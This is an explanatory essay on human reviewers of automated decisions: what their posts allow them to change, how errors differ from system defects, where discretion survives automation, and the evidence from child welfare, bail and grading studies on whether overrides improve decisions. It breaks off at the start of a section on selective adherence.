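# Human Reviewers of Automated Decisions: Discretion, Routines and the Duty to Report Defects

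## What reviewers of automated decisions do and what they can change

Public agencies, hospitals, employers and online platforms use software to make or propose decisions about individual people, such as whether a benefit continues, what a scan shows, who gets a job interview or whether a post stays online. Often they also assign a person, the reviewer, to check the software's output, which is the score, recommendation or finished decision it produces for one case. Lawyers and engineers usually speak of a "human in the loop" or "human oversight". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses "human oversight" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to mean the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

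*Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) recounts that the builders of early expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s saw human intervention as inefficient or inconsistent, and tried to capture expertise in rules that could run without supervision. In its account, public failures changed this attitude. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, gave racially biased results in American courts, and IBM's Watson recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

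### Four kinds of post

"Human review" covers quite different jobs. Some reviewers approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram with the software's suggested category beside it and then signs the report, and nothing happens to the patient until the radiologist acts.

Other reviewers monitor a running system and step in when it goes wrong. On a video platform, a filter might take down clips all day without waiting for anyone, while a moderator watches what is disappearing, puts some of it back and perhaps has a way to pause the filter. (Plenty of content moderators do approval work instead. Software flags an item and, as the EDPS describes, they have seconds to judge it.)

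Appeals reviewers review a decision only after it has taken effect, and only if somebody objects. Dutch student grants worked this way from 1986. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

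Auditors check samples of decisions. For example, an employer that uses software to screen job applications could have someone compare one in ten of last month's results with the CVs. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives ten per cent as an example rate and recommends sampling both positive and negative outcomes. Sampling both is important in hiring because a recruiter who meets only shortlisted candidates won't see the good applicants the software rejected.

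Reviewers see the system differently depending on their role. The radiologist sees every case, but one at a time. The appeals officer sees only the cases of people who had the knowledge and stamina to object. An auditor can compare many cases, but only after the decisions have affected the people in the sample.

### Five features of a post

Two people in the same kind of post can differ greatly in what they are able to do. Five features account for most of the difference.

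Reviewers may see only a score, or also the data and reasons behind it. The EDPS recommends giving them plain-language summaries of the system's logic and showing how confident the system is in each output. The time allowed also matters. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people with very little time to deliberate stay close to the algorithm's suggestion. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without enough checking. A competent reviewer knows both the subject and where the particular system tends to fail.

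The remaining two features are both kinds of authority. Authority over the case is the power to override an output for one person, by replacing or disregarding it. Authority over the system is the power to change a rule, correct a data source or switch the system off. The EDPS recommends that an operator's task description state that overriding is possible. It separately recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. This is only part of authority over the system, because an operator who can halt the system may have no say in how it runs after it restarts.

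Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm but lacked most of what they needed to use that authority well. According to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

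Lists of conditions for effective review tend to focus on individual cases. The EDPS takes four from earlier research: a means to intervene and override, access to the relevant information, the agency to use the override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer could meet all four and still be unable to change the rules behind the outputs. Experts can lack that power too. When Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

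### Errors and defects

An error is a wrong output in a single case. A defect is a fault in the system, its data or its rules that produces errors repeatedly. If a clerk mistypes one date of birth and a pension is wrongly refused, the refusal is an error, but the system has no defect. If the software reads every date in the wrong order, that is a defect, and each pension wrongly refused as a result is an error. Reviewers of individual cases see errors and have to infer a defect, usually from several similar errors.

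HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it had the Home Office match its records against airline data. HMRC knew that the data had gaps, so in a 2024 pilot experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the family. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that for the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in each case without waiting for the claimant to answer.

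Families in Northern Ireland were particularly badly affected. Some had flown out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and driven home. The Irish border has no routine passport checks, as BBC News' *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* explains, so the government had a record of their departure but not their return. Across the rollout, HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, while 59% either proved eligible or were dropped after the payroll check.

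HMRC stopped payments on the basis of a match, which was only supposed to be a reason to ask questions. When the family was eligible, stopping the payment was plainly an error. The 59% figure does not by itself prove that the rollout had a new defect. The comparable figure in the pilot was 46%, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The Belfast cases are better evidence, because the same gap in the data repeatedly produced the same mistake.

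HMRC later told a parliamentary committee that it had apologised to the claimants it found eligible, reinstated their awards and backdated the payments. An officer with authority over one case can reinstate an award, but that does not protect the next family to fly out of Belfast from the same error. An officer working on individual claims could not supply missing border records, and moving the payroll check back to the start and choosing the Home Office's matching method were decisions about the process. HMRC dealt with the defect by changing that process. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October and brought back a simplified payroll check. When it started again in March 2026, the National Audit Office reports, it excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland, ran the payroll check first and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

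Adding reviewers can reduce the number of errors without fixing their causes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and if they didn't answer, it began to take their tax refunds and wages. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a later audit that found 93% of the fully automated accusations to be wrong, against 44% of those a human had reviewed. The comparison was not controlled, and the reviewers may have handled different cases, but an error rate of 44% is still very bad. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination. The EDPS would instead treat a system's design as deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and would not have anyone put it into production until that changes.

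Attentive reviewers cannot make up for every fault. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) treats the human's role as a set of technical design choices and argues that some arrangements are prone to failures that person cannot control.

### From caseworkers to system designers

The history of the split between the two kinds of authority begins with officials who had a great deal of say over individual cases and no software. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called them street-level bureaucrats. They are teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Prison guards write up inmates for "silent insolence", a charge that depends on how the guard interprets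 a look.

Lipsky thought rules still constrained these officials. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and categories of eligibility. But caseloads are too large for officials to give each person the attention the work ideally calls for, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Because these shortcuts become the policy that citizens encounter, frontline officials make policy as well as carry it out. Lipsky also wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

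Some Dutch agencies had already automated much of their decision-making. Bovens and Zouridis report that officials in the old student grants office often knew the students, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned to ask how a student was doing. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the official, still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. Researchers call this quasi-automation. In 1986 the work shifted to typing in forms, and by the late 1990s students were increasingly entering their own data. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Traffic fines were similarly automated after 1990. Cameras recorded the speeding car, computers issued the fine, and an official looked at the case only if the driver appealed.

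Their main claim is that discretion remained but passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists, who never met a student. These people decided what a vague term in the statute means, which data to use and how one procedure connects to the next. In the grants system, they translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm in a way that the administrative court did not accept. That was a defect in the sense used here, and no clerk entering forms could have repaired it.

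Decisions under the older arrangement could be unfair. Officials gave young women smaller grants because they could sew their own clothes, and one head of department refused a student after seeing the student arrive by car, a chance observation that would not affect an automated decision.

According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), computers were making 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions by 2014, and they decided some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials handled the rest, mostly cases that the software had marked as a fraud risk or could not process for lack of data, so the software also determined which cases a person would see. Officials' authority over a case could also be limited. In some of these systems, staff who withdrew a decision could not delete it and could only add a note that it was inaccurate.

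Zouridis and colleagues limit their argument to large agencies that make routine decisions in bulk, and they make no claim about schools, courts or social work. They also note that formal power has not moved, because a minister or senior manager must still approve each new application. They describe a shift in who has the practical say over how a rule is applied to a person's case.

### What people expect from review

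Legislators who require a human in the loop seldom explain what purpose that person should serve. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible purposes, including less flattering ones such as protecting jobs or showing that somebody has acted. Four come up most often in arguments about decisions on individuals.

Reviewers should make decisions more accurate by catching outputs that are factually wrong or that are reasonable in general but wrong for a particular person. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can be given a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate.

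Reviewers who approve outputs one by one may find it hard to notice, as people hope they will, when a system treats some group worse than others, as facial recognition has done with Black women. Each rejection can look defensible by itself even when the pattern across a thousand does not. An auditor with a sample of decisions is much better placed to see that pattern.

The argument from dignity is harder to pin down and has two versions. The strong version holds that deciding something important about a person by machine treats that person as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, values the human for listening to the person's particular circumstances, giving reasons and letting the person contest the result. Under the weaker version, a reviewer who never reads the file adds nothing.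 The law has separate tests for whether such a reviewer counts.

Finally, people want someone to hold to account. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Their list leaves out the fifth feature of a post, authority over the system. An HMRC officer who met all four conditions could reasonably answer for leaving an eligible family's claim suspended for weeks, but hardly for the missing records at the Irish border.

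## Where discretion remains after automation

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that an official applying a general rule to a case nobody foresaw can work out what the rule ought to mean for it before deciding, whereas a trained algorithm decides first. The algorithm sorts the case by a boundary between categories that it derived from past examples, and developers can move that boundary only afterwards, often because a decision has turned out to be wrong. For instance, a content filter may misjudge a new slur with high confidence.

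Facebook's ban on nudity shows how human moderators and algorithms differ in handling unclear cases. In 2008 mothers protested when the company acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and Facebook changed its policy to allow such pictures. The new policy did not settle whether a photograph showed breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. Moderators debated these questions and decided what to allow as they went. An algorithm that detects nudity classifies each of these photographs based on its training, even though nobody may have considered the question.

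Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing about classifiers of this sort, and their claim is weaker for current language models, which can reason about an unfamiliar case before answering. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* that the claim also mainly describes software that has replaced the official, whereas in many systems people and software produce the decision together. This second limitation matters more for reviewers. To explain what people still decide in those shared systems, the paper uses a theory about French offices and factories in the 1950s.

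### Crozier's theory of uncertainty and power

The sociologist Michel Crozier began studying the Paris postal cheque centre in 1954 and the state tobacco factories in 1956. Both had rules for almost everything. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier explains that staff as well as managers might want such rules, because they let managers predict what everyone will do and protect staff from favouritism. Competitive examinations governed promotion from one grade to the next, and seniority largely decided who got which job within a grade. Supervisors could neither reward nor punish anyone, so they had little to do except make sure people followed the rules.

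Rules never cover everything, so some decisions still need judgement. Favouritism could return if local supervisors made these decisions, so the organisation passes them up to managers who are too far away for staff to pressure. These managers have no first-hand knowledge of the problems, and the people who do have no authority to decide. In the factories, for example, the director and assistant director had to settle shop-floor problems they didn't know directly.

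Neither rules nor distant managers can control some events. In the tobacco factories, the important one was a machine breaking down, because only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines. Pääkkönen and colleagues recount that these workers could choose how and when to make a repair as long as they appeared to keep to the rules. Since nearly everything else in the factory was predictable, their control over breakdowns made them very hard to command.

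"Power" here has the meaning Michel Crozier gave it. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, explains that he saw power as part of a relationship, not something a person owns. One person has power over another if they can get the other to do what they want. People who depend little on others are free to be unpredictable and can bargain over whether to cooperate.

French public employees used the *grève du zèle* as a protest, paralysing the work by following every rule to the letter. If strict obedience stops an office, the office must normally rely on things its rules don't mention.

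In the last step of Crozier's model, a rule gives a bad result in some case, and the organisation comes under pressure to make the rule more detailed and more binding instead of dropping it. That leaves even less room to adjust, and the original problem remains. Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one that cannot correct its behaviour by learning from its errors. He based the model on two French organisations and acknowledged this limit.

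### Judges and crowdworkers

Pääkkönen and colleagues treat algorithms as an especially rigid set of rules. If Crozier was right, automating more of a process should concentrate discretion in the tasks that still need human judgement, and give power to the people who do those tasks.

Pääkkönen and colleagues use Christin's fieldwork in American criminal courts to illustrate how discretion remains after automation. In these courts, software predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its promoters hoped it would make judges' decisions more objective, but Christin found that judges often ignored the predictions, manipulated them or criticised them openly. A score does not specify how much it should count as evidence. Courts normally settle such matters by precedent, but a new tool has none, so judges decide what the score means and whether to take it seriously. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect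 judges to keep this power until the tools become part of legal tradition.

Crowdworkers are in a much weaker position. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, people do small online tasks for clients, and software matches workers to tasks and assesses the results. The software may reject good work because it differs trivially from the model answer. Neither workers nor clients can change the assessment algorithm, and in practice workers cannot override its decisions. Instead, they swap advice through private channels about which clients are reliable and which solutions are likely to pass. According to Gray and Suri's research, on which this case draws, automation moved the work of coordinating tasks and workers from the platform's employees to the workers and clients.

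"Power" is too strong a word for this. The maintenance workers could make managers bargain with them, whereas the crowdworkers mostly have an extra chore, which Pääkkönen and colleagues themselves describe as a negative duty. Dealing with what the rules leave open gives people leverage only if somebody else needs them to do it and can't easily find someone else. Reviewers may or may not be in that position. In an automated agency, the closest counterpart to the maintenance workers is the engineer who can repair the software. A reviewer who can correct one output but not the system is more like a machine operator.

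Pääkkönen and colleagues chose their cases to show people making use of uncertainty, so we can't use them to estimate how common this is. The cases are more useful for identifying where to look for discretion. Before there is a score, someone has to decide what data to enter and which category fits the person. Someone then has to decide what the score means, as the judges did. At any stage, someone may also have to decide that a case is exceptional.

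### What Danish caseworkers leave out of the record

Danish job centres must sort people on cash benefits into match groups. Someone who could take a full-time job within three months belongs in group 2.2, "ready to work". Someone with problems beyond unemployment, such as a serious illness or an addiction, belongs in group 2.3, "ready for activation measures", which means courses and other help towards becoming employable. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied how caseworkers at a large job centre near Copenhagen used these groups. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers there during four weeks spread over seven months.

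Many people fitted neither group. Caseworkers need documents to put someone in 2.3, and medical records can take a long time to arrive or never come. One caseworker had a client who hadn't worked for eight years and was still formally "ready to work". The caseworker was sure this was wrong but could not change it without the documents.

So the caseworkers made their own categories. They spoke of "light" and "heavy" 2.2s, the "best" 2.3s, and "coming" 2.3s whose documents had not yet arrived. A caseworker who ran a job skills course invited only the "best 2.3s", and colleagues used the labels to decide who should handle a difficult client. One caseworker had a "heavy" client, called Lene in the study, who found it hard even to get up in the morning. The law required Lene to apply for two jobs a week or risk losing benefits. The caseworker asked for only two applications over the next two weeks,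 knowing that the law did not allow it.

None of the labels went into the computer. The caseworkers explained that clients have a right to read their files and would be hurt to find themselves described as "heavy". They also worried that outsiders would misread the words, and that a label would stay with someone after their behaviour had changed.

This caused trouble for computer scientists on the same research project, who were trying to predict long-term unemployment from the centre's records and needed to know why people moved between match groups. The reasons caseworkers most often recorded for closing a match group were "other" and "change to other match group". More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the caseworkers had never recorded the distinctions they used.

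Crozier noticed something similar at the postal cheque centre. Musselin recounts that the people who made decisions there lacked information held by others, who had no interest in passing it on. The Danish caseworkers gave moral rather than tactical reasons for their silence. This doesn't contradict Crozier's theory, because the strategies he attributed to people were his own reconstructions and seldom conscious plans. Whatever their motive, the caseworkers kept control of the knowledge needed to make a prediction.

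The silence also affects later reviewers, who might compare an output with the file, find that the software handled a "2.2" correctly, and never learn that the caseworkers thought the person unfit for work.

### Simple decisions and exceptional cases

Caseworkers do not want to keep every decision for themselves. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no part in four decisions in the case. The results for three of the decisions were as follows.

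| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Start an internship gently | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Move to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Interviews with job centre staff and observations of client meetings by Flügge and colleagues suggest that requesting a client's medical records can take judgement. The step had looked like the easiest to automate, and many participants considered it almost standard. But some clients take the request as a breach of trust, so asking too early can damage the working relationship. One caseworker first met a client in a psychiatric hospital, a situation in which doctors may still be working out the diagnosis. Another pointed out that medical records are the wrong place to start if a client lost a job because of staff cuts or a quarrel with the boss.

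The rule "request records if illness may prevent work" is easy to program, but someone still has to judge whether illness is the problem and whether this is the right time to ask. The caseworkers still thought an algorithm's advice could be useful. Managers have to approve the cost of records, and a recommendation from the software could help a caseworker persuade them. The software would then be another means of bargaining, a use that people don't usually expect of decision support but that Crozier would probably have recognised.

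Dutch tax officials face a similar problem when they inspect small and medium-sized businesses. Their organisation selects the businesses centrally, based on predetermined risks. The official has to find out whether anything is wrong and, if so, whether the cause was mistake, negligence or fraud. In *How to prove, how to interpret and what to do?*, Raaphorst (2017) interviewed 17 of these officials about difficult situations and analysed 37 of the stories they told.

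Only four stories were about information, meaning a lack of proof. For example, an official might be convinced that a restaurant was hiding some of its takings but still have to produce a calculation that both the owner and a judge would accept.

Twelve cases were about interpretation. The standards were vague or in conflict, so more facts would not have helped. The tax administration had told its officials to accept returns that were "good enough", and one official wondered whether that meant overlooking a thousand euros or ten thousand. The same official had inspected an employment agency that was underpaying by about €120,000 a year because it was registered in the wrong sector. The official could have corrected four years of underpayment, but believed this would bankrupt the agency, which employed 500 people.

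In the other 21 stories, officials faced what Raaphorst calls action uncertainty. They had to improvise, often face to face, and feared losing control of the situation. One official phoned a business owner to arrange a visit, and the owner ranted furiously while nine colleagues were in the official's office. Others had negotiations go wrong or faced expensive advisers waiting for a procedural mistake.

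The counts don't show how often each problem arises, since Raaphorst asked for stories about difficult situations, and the policy deliberately gave these officials more discretion than most have. But the stories show that more data would remove only some of the uncertainty. A better risk score might have helped an official choose which employment agency to visit, but it could not have helped them decide whether collecting the tax was worth 500 jobs.

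Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, went much further with automation. Since 2017 a software robot has processed applications for social assistance, the benefit for people who cannot otherwise support themselves. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) is based on eleven interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers, internal reports, and a trial of the online application. According to the municipality, the robot handled at least part of the work in 85% of digital applications and all of it in 30%.

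A manager described how the municipality had filmed a caseworker and programmed the robot to follow the same steps. The robot logs in to the case management system, copies the applicant's details and checks them against information from other agencies. It also checks for a working activity plan, which sets out what the applicant will do to become self-supporting. A caseworker draws up this plan with the applicant at a meeting. What the plan asks of the applicant and whether it suits them depend on the caseworker's judgement, even if the robot's check is entirely mechanical.

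Caseworkers also kept the complicated refusals and the appeals. Granting an application was easier to program than refusing one, because a refusal can rest on many grounds and the municipality has to justify the one it gives. As Crozier would predict, the standard cases were automated and people kept the ones that needed explaining. Some staff had at first resisted the new division of work, and caseworkers worried that people might hold them responsible for a refusal if they helped too actively with the appeal.

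### Inconsistency and prejudice

Officials' discretion also has a bad record, which is one reason governments automate. Petersen (2021), in *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, describes a Danish policy of preferring "objective criteria over discretion", and notes that a Danish–English dictionary translates *vilkårlig* as "arbitrary, random, discretionary". Crozier saw the rules in French offices as part of a struggle against favouritism and discrimination. Alkhatib and Bernstein also acknowledge that officials can be unfair. Judges may dismiss cases against white defendants more readily than others. A teacher who waives a course requirement for anyone who asks may unintentionally favour men, because women are less likely to ask for exceptions.

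Some officials share the worry. The Dutch inspector who spared the employment agency kept wondering why one business got a correction and another did not. A caseworker in Trelleborg was glad to decide by the rules without dealing with applicants' anger and disappointment.

After three years of fieldwork in two Danish municipalities, Petersen argues that caseworkers negotiate their judgements with colleagues, and that critics are wrong to picture discretion as an individual following a hunch. Raaphorst's officials also consulted colleagues, and the same inspector recommended discussing grey areas with two or three others. This probably makes decisions less random, but it protects much less against prejudice, because colleagues can share the same one. The Danish caseworkers' labels for clients included "the lazy" and "those who smell of alcohol", and caseworkers often took them over from a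 colleague along with the case. Clients could not challenge a label that nobody had written down. The caseworkers left such labels out of the files partly out of kindness, but people have the right to read their files so that they can find out what officials think of them.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the remaining discretion as a safeguard in itself, but it doesn't show that automation removes discretion, or even the prejudice. Software that applies one rule to everybody will carry forward any unfairness in what people enter. This could have happened in Los Angeles, where staff at different agencies recorded homeless applicants' answers differently before an algorithm ranked the applicants for housing. In Trelleborg, the robot could treat every activity plan alike while one caseworker wrote harsher plans than another.

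Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not test whether Trelleborg's decisions were fair and uniform, and they interviewed no applicants. The Danish and Dutch studies relied largely on officials' accounts of their own work, and people are not good at recognising their own prejudices. Measuring how overrides change decisions would answer only part of the question, because much of the judgement happens before the system produces an output. A fuller test would compare what different caseworkers enter for similar people.

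## When reviewers override, and whether it improves decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000, which corrects 40 wrong decisions but changes 60 right ones to wrong. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 880.

This reviewer does better than chance. Someone who overrode 100 outputs at random would correct about ten errors and end with about 820 correct decisions. The reviewer's overrides hit errors four times as often but still lower accuracy, because in yes-or-no cases overrides help only if more than half of them correct real errors. That is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate. If it had got 990 cases right, a reviewer who corrected all ten errors would improve accuracy only by making fewer than ten mistaken overrides.

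Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let *p* be the share of overrides that hit errors, *g* the gain from correcting a wrong output and *l* the loss from spoiling a right one. An average override then gains *pg* and loses (1 − *p*)*l*, so overriding pays when

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*

Suppose that failing to investigate when a child is in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. Hotline workers who override advice not to investigate then do more good than harm if more than one in ten of those overrides is right, but overrides of advice to investigate must be right more than nine times in ten. An override rate that combines both kinds is therefore a poor guide to whether overriding improves decisions.

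Finding *p* is the hard part, because it requires knowing what the right decision would have been. A software fault in Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, gave researchers an unusual way to check.

### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline hear allegations of abuse and neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses records from earlier child welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. The worker sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the family. If the removal score reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline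 it.

For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the worker had a real choice.

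The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The second rate is lower, as it should be, but more than half of the mislabelled families still got a visit. Some of them may have needed one anyway. Below the highest scores, workers showed no clear sign of discounting an inflated score.

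De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers made the corrections mainly because they could still open the county's records and see the history that the tool had read as zero. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the original data.

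The study's benchmark is the score the tool should have shown, which is only a prediction about the child. So the study is good evidence that workers can make up for corrupted inputs, but not that they make better decisions than the tool when it works. The tool seems to have helped the workers too. After its introduction, the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, while the rate of investigation stayed at about 45%.

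Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children on the same hotline, and that workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. These figures are as reported by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding erroneous decisions.

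A narrower gap doesn't prove that the overrides were correct, because workers could also narrow it by investigating white families needlessly or by leaving Black children in danger. It also doesn't show that the hotline became fairer when the tool arrived, since De-Arteaga and colleagues compared investigation rates before and after and found no significant change in racial disparity. Both findings could be true if the tool on its own would have widened the gap and the workers prevented that.

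A later field experiment suggests that risk scores, and not only human reviewers, can make decisions fairer. In *Better Together?* (2025), giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced the disproportionate investigation of Black children among those with low scores. This may be because a low score prompts the worker to compare the child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

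### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody observes

The evidence from bail courts is much less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main results.

By law, these judges must release most defendants before trial and may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Software scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

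A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests because more people are free to miss court or be arrested. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of that 80% are people the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Depending on what we assume about these defendants, from the best about all of them to the worst about all of them, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm can be anything from 0% to 98%.

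To fill the gap, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less by chance. The judges see similar people but release different shares of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that among defendants with scores below some cut-off, 12% get into trouble under judges who release 80% of the group, and 14% under judges who release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained. Angelova and colleagues repeated this at many cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

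On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These results depend on extending the line correctly, although other ways of drawing it gave similar results. They also depend on the judges pursuing the goal the law sets. A judge who releases a parent for the children's sake may look unskilled despite knowing the risk exactly. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that such other goals fully explain the findings. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since they depend on where the police are as well as on what people do.

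This study and the Allegheny County study tested different skills, so both findings can be true even though they seem to contradict each other. The hotline workers had to notice when a faulty calculation had produced the wrong score, whereas the judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working as intended. The same person could do the first and still fail at the second.

Employers face a similar problem when they let managers overrule a hiring test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overruled the test made worse hires.

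### Errors that reviewers leave alone

Reviewers with mediocre judgement could still improve decisions somewhat if they focused on the worst outputs. In autumn 2021, Sele and Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland. The students read short profiles of strangers and predicted how each had done in a maths test, helped by an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. The experimenters chose the estimates so that both sources gave almost the same number.

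Sele and Chugunova report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs) that students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. The adjustments lowered accuracy overall, though the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates.

Students chose the model over equally accurate people 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. With that option, they also felt more confident in their predictions. An agency could easily mistake that confidence for a sign that decisions had improved.

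The students had only a short profile to go on, so they probably couldn't tell which estimates were far off. In a newer experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for one piece of student work. The teachers saw a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. For others, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The experimenters also varied whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI system.

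A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from AI ended up about 1.6 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, teachers were 1.9 points away if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 if they thought it came from AI, which is not a reliable difference.

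The AI label therefore harmed only students whose marks were too low. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took a harsh mark as a sign that the AI grader was competent, but they asked teachers about its competence after the teachers had given their own marks, so the answers may partly be justifications of those marks. The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

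This survey covered one exercise and affected no real student. Still, the teachers on average closed only about half of the gap in the harsh case, and missing information doesn't explain why. Experiments on detection in medicine, where the right answer is much harder to see, raise further problems.

### Selective adherence

People may also show selective adherence, following an output when it matches what they already believe and discounting it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in the Netherlands by asking people to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go.

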